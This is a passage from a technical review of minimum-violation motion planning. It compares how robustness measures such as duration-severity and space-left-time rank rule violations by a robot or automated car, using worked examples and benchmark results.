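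Traffic rules also conflict. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, give an example from the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. A ship must hold its course and speed for a vessel overtaking it, but turn to starboard for one crossing its path. If both vessels arrive at once, the ship has to break one of these rules, and the law doesn't specify which.

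Many traffic violations have both a size and a duration. A car can exceed the speed limit by a little or a lot, for a second or a minute. In a master's thesis on two streets in Munich, Ahmed (2025) found cars that sped for extended periods and others that left the right-hand lane for more than 30 seconds.

### From a shuttle to a busy junction

One line of work began with *Minimum-Violation Velocity Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Halder and Althoff, 2022), which presents a planner for a driverless shuttle built by the automotive supplier ZF. The shuttle is much like the hospital robot. It follows a fixed path, so the planner chooses only its speed. When the shuttle can't obey every rule, the planner violates the less important ones first.

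That planner searched for the best speeds step by step, which restricted the choice of measure. Halder and colleagues later noted that such a search needs costs it can add up along the way, which makes it unsuitable for STL robustness scores.

In 2023, Halder, Christ and Althoff planned for situations where a violation is inevitable, such as when a car deliberately crosses a red light. Their method solved a separate optimisation problem for each rule, in order of importance. The Technical University of Munich (2023) advertised a student project to compare ways of combining the robustness margin with time robustness. Halder and colleagues published such a comparison in 2026, covering eleven measures.

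### Duration, with and without severity

Two of the eleven come from research on monitoring, which checks observed driving against the rules. Finkeldei, Wolf and colleagues proposed them in *Enhanced traffic rule monitoring using model-predictive and duration-aware robustness* (2025). "Model-predictive" refers to an approach developed by Lin, Li and Althoff (2023), in which software predicts several possible paths for nearby vehicles and checks each against the rule.

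Halder and colleagues give the formulas for the two duration-aware scores. Suppose a car violates an "always" rule, and a₁, …, aₘ are the rule's scores at the m steps, negative where the car breaks it. Then

duration = −(number of negative scores) / m

duration-severity = (min(a₁, 0) + … + min(aₘ, 0)) / m

The first measure is the share of steps in violation, and the second is the average excess in m/s. The scores for the hospital routes are as follows.

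| Plan | Duration | Duration-severity |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| B | −0.6 | −0.06 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.05 |

Duration ranks the plans in the same order as a count of violating steps, and duration-severity ranks them by total excess. For a violated "always" rule, duration-severity has the same formula as the arithmetic-geometric mean of Mehdipour and colleagues, except that they scale the signals.

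The two scores differ for a failed "eventually". The arithmetic-geometric mean averages over all the steps, so it ranked the robot that nearly reached the bed below one that stayed at a distance throughout. Duration-severity, as Halder and colleagues define it, uses the best moment instead, so the robot that came close scores −0.1 and the other −0.4. This order is more sensible for a norm that required only one successful step.

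A designer can also write the permitted duration into the norm. Standard STL cannot express how long a condition holds in total, so *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that counts the steps at which a formula is true and compares the total with a threshold. A hospital could use it to allow at most two seconds of speeding in any ten-second window. Only plan B would then violate the norm. This helps if the hospital does tolerate two seconds of speeding, but a plan with one second of speeding would no longer rank above a plan with two.

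### Adding time to size

Halder and colleagues designed one of the eleven measures themselves, the space-left-time score. For a comparison f ≥ 0 that fails at step k, the score is

−max over τ of (w·τ/K + |f(k + τ)|).

Here K is the number of the last step, and w is a weight the designer chooses. The maximum is taken over every τ for which the comparison fails at all steps from k to k + τ. If the comparison holds at step k, the score is positive and τ covers the steps for which it continues to hold. The formula has to use the absolute value of f. Otherwise plan A would score +0.8 and pass as compliant, and the measure would not be sound, contrary to what Halder and colleagues say.

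For an "always" norm, the severity of a trip is the largest total reached at any violating step. A step's total is its excess plus w/K for every earlier step of the same violation. Plan A has only one violating step, so its severity is 0.8 whatever the weight w. Plan B's severity is 0.1 + 5w/9, reached at the last of its six violating steps. Plan C's severity is 0.5 + w/9, and plan D's is 0.25 + w/9.

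The weight therefore decides the order:

| Weight w | Order, least bad first |
|---|---|
| below about 0.34 | B, D, C, A |
| 0.34 to 0.9 | D, B, C, A |
| 0.9 to 1.26 | D, C, B, A |
| 1.26 to 2.7 | D, C, A, B |
| 2.7 to 4.95 | D, A, C, B |
| above 4.95 | A, D, C, B |

With a small weight, the plans rank as they do under the robustness margin, and with a large weight they rank as they do under a step count, except that size now breaks the tie between C and D. Changing the exponent of a power mean also moves the ranking between these two extremes. In both cases, plan D is the least bad in the middle of the range.

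The weight w is easy to interpret because it is the amount that a violation lasting the whole trip adds to the severity. The nurse would rather have a minute at 1.1 m/s than one second at 1.8 m/s. On a trip of sixty one-second steps, the minute at 1.1 m/s has a severity of 0.1 + w and the second at 1.8 m/s has a severity of 0.8, so w must be below 0.7 to match this preference.

Halder and colleagues divide by K so that the penalty for time does not depend on the length of the planner's time steps, but it does depend on how far ahead the planner looks. With w = 0.5 and ten steps, plan D is the least bad. If the planner looks twenty steps ahead and the robot complies in the ten extra steps, each second of speeding adds less than half as much, and plan B becomes the least bad. An engineer who extends the horizon should raise the weight in proportion.

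The score also depends on when the worst moment of a violation comes. Suppose w = 1 and a robot on the ten-step trip drives at 1.8 m/s for one second and then at 1.1 m/s for five. Its severity is 0.8, the same as plan A's, so the five extra seconds of speeding add nothing. If the order is reversed, the fastest second comes after five seconds of violation and the severity is about 1.36. A speed limit gives no reason to treat accelerating during a violation as so much worse than slowing down, and an average would score the two trips the same.

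A violation also does not always add to the score after an interruption. If a robot returns to the limit for one step, the time added to later steps restarts from zero, as it does with time robustness.

### Sorting violations into bands

Halder and colleagues compare rules in strict order of importance. They don't use these scores directly, because an exact comparison would let a tiny difference on one rule outweigh a large difference on a less important one. In their example, a plan with costs of 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second would beat a plan with costs of 3.006 and 2.

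As a remedy, Halder and colleagues divide each rule's costs into bands and compare only the band numbers. Band 0 contains only compliant trajectories, and the highest band has no upper limit. For a speed limit, a designer might end the first band at 1 km/h over and put 10 km/h over in a much higher band. For collisions, they use a single band, so every collision counts the same.

The bands also make the planning problem easier to solve. The planner writes the band numbers one after another as binary digits, starting with the most important rule, and reads the result as a single number, so a solver only has to minimise that number. In the overtaking example, collision avoidance gets one digit, progress gets three and lane keeping gets two. The plan that passes the broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane gets 5, waiting behind the vehicle gets 20, and hitting it gets 48. On 1,750 driving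 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners, solving for the single number took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for solving the rules one at a time.

For a single norm, bands can create ties but can't reverse a ranking, because a larger violation never gets a lower band. A ranking can reverse only when there is a second rule. In the paper's example, two cars pass the broken-down vehicle without returning to their lane, and one gets slightly further ahead but strays further from the lane. Making progress takes priority over staying in lane, so an exact comparison ranks that car higher. If both cars fall into the same band for progress, the lane rule breaks the tie and the other car ranks higher.

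The same can happen in the hospital if the planner measures speeding by its worst moment and uses bands of 0.3 m/s. Plans B and D, which exceed the limit by 0.1 and 0.25 m/s, tie in the first band. If a less important norm sets an arrival time and only plan D meets it, the planner chooses plan D, although it would choose plan B if it compared the excesses exactly. Many people would welcome that choice, but a negligible difference can still decide the outcome at the edge of a band, because an excess of 0.30 m/s falls into the first band and one of 0.31 m/s into the second.

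Halder and colleagues tested how much bands change the outcome by comparing the best banded plans with the best plans under an exact comparison on 10,000 small artificial problems. Each problem had eight ranked rules that successively required a moving point to be below or above some value. In one problem with five bands per rule, the banded solution broke the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third rule, as the exact solution could not. Across all the problems, the gap between the banded and exact solutions shrank as the number of bands grew.

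This shows that fine bands approximate the exact ranking well. But the exact ranking may not be the right target, since one reason for introducing bands was that some exact differences don't matter. A designer who wants the bands to reflect severity still has to decide where each band ends.

### Twenty-one ways past a broken-down vehicle

Halder and colleagues compared the measures on the earlier overtaking example. They drew 21 trajectories by hand for each of two moments during the manoeuvre and scored each trajectory for staying in lane. At the second moment, the car is already outside its lane and needs to get back. They show six of the eleven measures and report that each of the other five behaves like one of these.

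| Measure | Trajectories with the same or nearly the same score |
|---|---|
| Robustness margin | second moment: the 11 that turn back towards the lane |
| Combined-time robustness | first moment: the 7 that stay in lane; second moment: all but the 3 that get the car completely back |
| Smoothed margin | second moment: 9 trajectories |
| Power mean, duration-severity, space-left-time | none of note |

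Combined-time robustness is a form of time robustness that counts how many steps a verdict lasts both before and after a given step. According to Halder and colleagues, the plain duration score behaves similarly. The arithmetic-geometric mean behaves like the power mean.

The margin fails because every plan includes the car's current position. If the car is 2 metres outside its lane and every plan brings it closer, the worst moment in each plan is the present one, so all the plans get the same score. Replanning at every step doesn't help, since each new plan starts with the car still outside the lane. A measure based only on time gives the same score to any two plans that leave the car outside the lane until the last step, even if one ends much nearer to the lane.

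The ties at the first moment matter less because every positive score becomes a cost of zero, so trajectories that stay in the lane would tie under all the measures.

The test also shows only whether a measure gives different manoeuvres different numbers. A measure can do that and still rank them in the wrong order. Halder and colleagues did not ask people which of the 21 trajectories they would prefer, although the study of reasonable driving had done so for pairs of drives.

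### Making way for an ambulance

A second test used the measures to control the car. At a simulated junction from CommonRoad, the car is about to turn left while vehicles with priority approach from both sides and an ambulance comes up behind. Another driver waits, then suddenly cuts in. The planner has twelve rules, ranked from the car's physical limits and collision avoidance down to comfort and punctuality. Making way for an ambulance ranks above staying in lane, so the car has to leave its lane and later return to it.

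The planner looked 15 steps ahead, each lasting 0.2 seconds. It drove the first step of its plan and then planned again, 70 times in all. Halder and colleagues repeated the run with different measures and again show results for only some of them.

With combined-time robustness, the car drove off the road and never returned to its lane. With the other measures shown, it moved right for the ambulance and then came back. With the margin, the score for staying in lane remained negative after the car left the lane. With space-left-time, the score fell steeply in the first ten rounds and stayed positive after round 45. The remaining measures gave similar results.

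Combined-time robustness probably fails here for the same reason it produced ties in the first test. If the car is too far out of its lane to get back within three seconds, all its plans score equally badly on the lane rule, and less important rules determine where it goes. A hospital robot with a similar planner could stay in a forbidden room if the door were too far away to reach within the planning horizon.

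Space-left-time avoids this partly because Halder and colleagues set the weight w to 15. With 15 steps, each extra step outside the lane then adds as much to the severity as being another metre out. The car can't move a metre sideways in one 0.2-second step during an ordinary return, so if it can't get back in time, the severity is highest at the last step of the plan. To lower it, the planner has to bring the car closer to the lane by then.

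A smaller weight can lose this benefit. With w = 3, an extra step outside the lane would count as only 0.2 metres. A car returning at a steady 1 m/s sideways covers that distance in one step, so all plans that return at this speed or faster would tie, as they do under the margin. Halder and colleagues say the weight is straightforward to tune because the designer only has to consider the range of the measured quantity, but the weight at which these ties appear also depends on how fast the car can return.

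Every rule had the same weight of 15, although some rules measure distance and others speed. If the speed rule is in metres per second, speeding for another 0.2 seconds adds as much to the severity as driving another 3.6 km/h over the limit. Before the planner sorts the scores into bands, a car driving 2 km/h too fast for three seconds would then have a severity of about 14.6 and one driving 36 km/h too fast for one second a severity of 14, though few drivers would agree that the first is worse. A smaller weight for speed would correct this without affecting the lane rule.

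Because the planner breaks rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve each violation. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The operator needs to understand why the planner ranked one violation as milder than another, so it helps that they can trace a bad space-left-time score to one rule.

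### Computing time on 1,750 scenarios

In the largest test, Halder and colleagues ran the planner with each of the eleven measures on 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios and recorded how long it took to find a plan.

| Measure | One evaluation of the lane rule (millionths of a second) | Whole plan (thousandths of a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness margin | 0.87 | 355.4 |
| Duration-severity | 0.89 | 355.9 |
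| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.90 | 356.7 |
| Power mean | 1.05 | 365.7 |
| Combined-time robustness | 1.62 | 373.1 |
| Space-left-time | 1.64 | 377.0 |

Space-left-time takes almost twice as long as the margin to evaluate once, because it has to look ahead from every step. For the whole plan the difference is about 6%, since the planner spends most of its time on other work, such as checking for collisions. The times for a single measure varied by around 40 milliseconds between scenarios, more than the difference between any two measures. Computing time is therefore a poor reason to prefer the margin.

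In this setup, though, planning with any of the measures was too slow for real driving. The planner needs a new plan every 0.2 seconds, but finding one took more than 0.35 seconds, even on a powerful workstation processor. Halder and colleagues leave tests on real vehicles to future work.

The results support measures that combine size and duration, but they don't favour space-left-time over the others. Duration-severity and the power mean also distinguished the manoeuvres, and duration-severity took about as much computing time as the margin. The main argument for space-left-time is that averaging can make a severe violation look mild when several rules are joined with "and". The comparison of driving behaviour could not test that argument, because it measured only how well the car kept to its lane.

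Lane keeping is also easy to measure, since the distance to the lane marking is an obvious measure of the violation's size. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, concentrates on junctions and cites accident figures in which driving too close accounts for 16.1% of accidents and inappropriate speed for 10.8%. The size of a violation is less clear at a junction. A car that enters when another has priority could be one metre or five metres into the junction, but the danger depends more on whether the other driver has to brake.

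Halder and colleagues do not qualitatively compare the trajectories that the measures produced in the 1,750 scenarios, explaining that solution quality depends heavily on the rules and on each measure's settings. That is a fair reason, since changing the exponent of a power mean or the weight in a space-left-time score might lead to different driving. Without that comparison, the evidence on how the measures affect driving comes from one overtaking manoeuvre and one junction.
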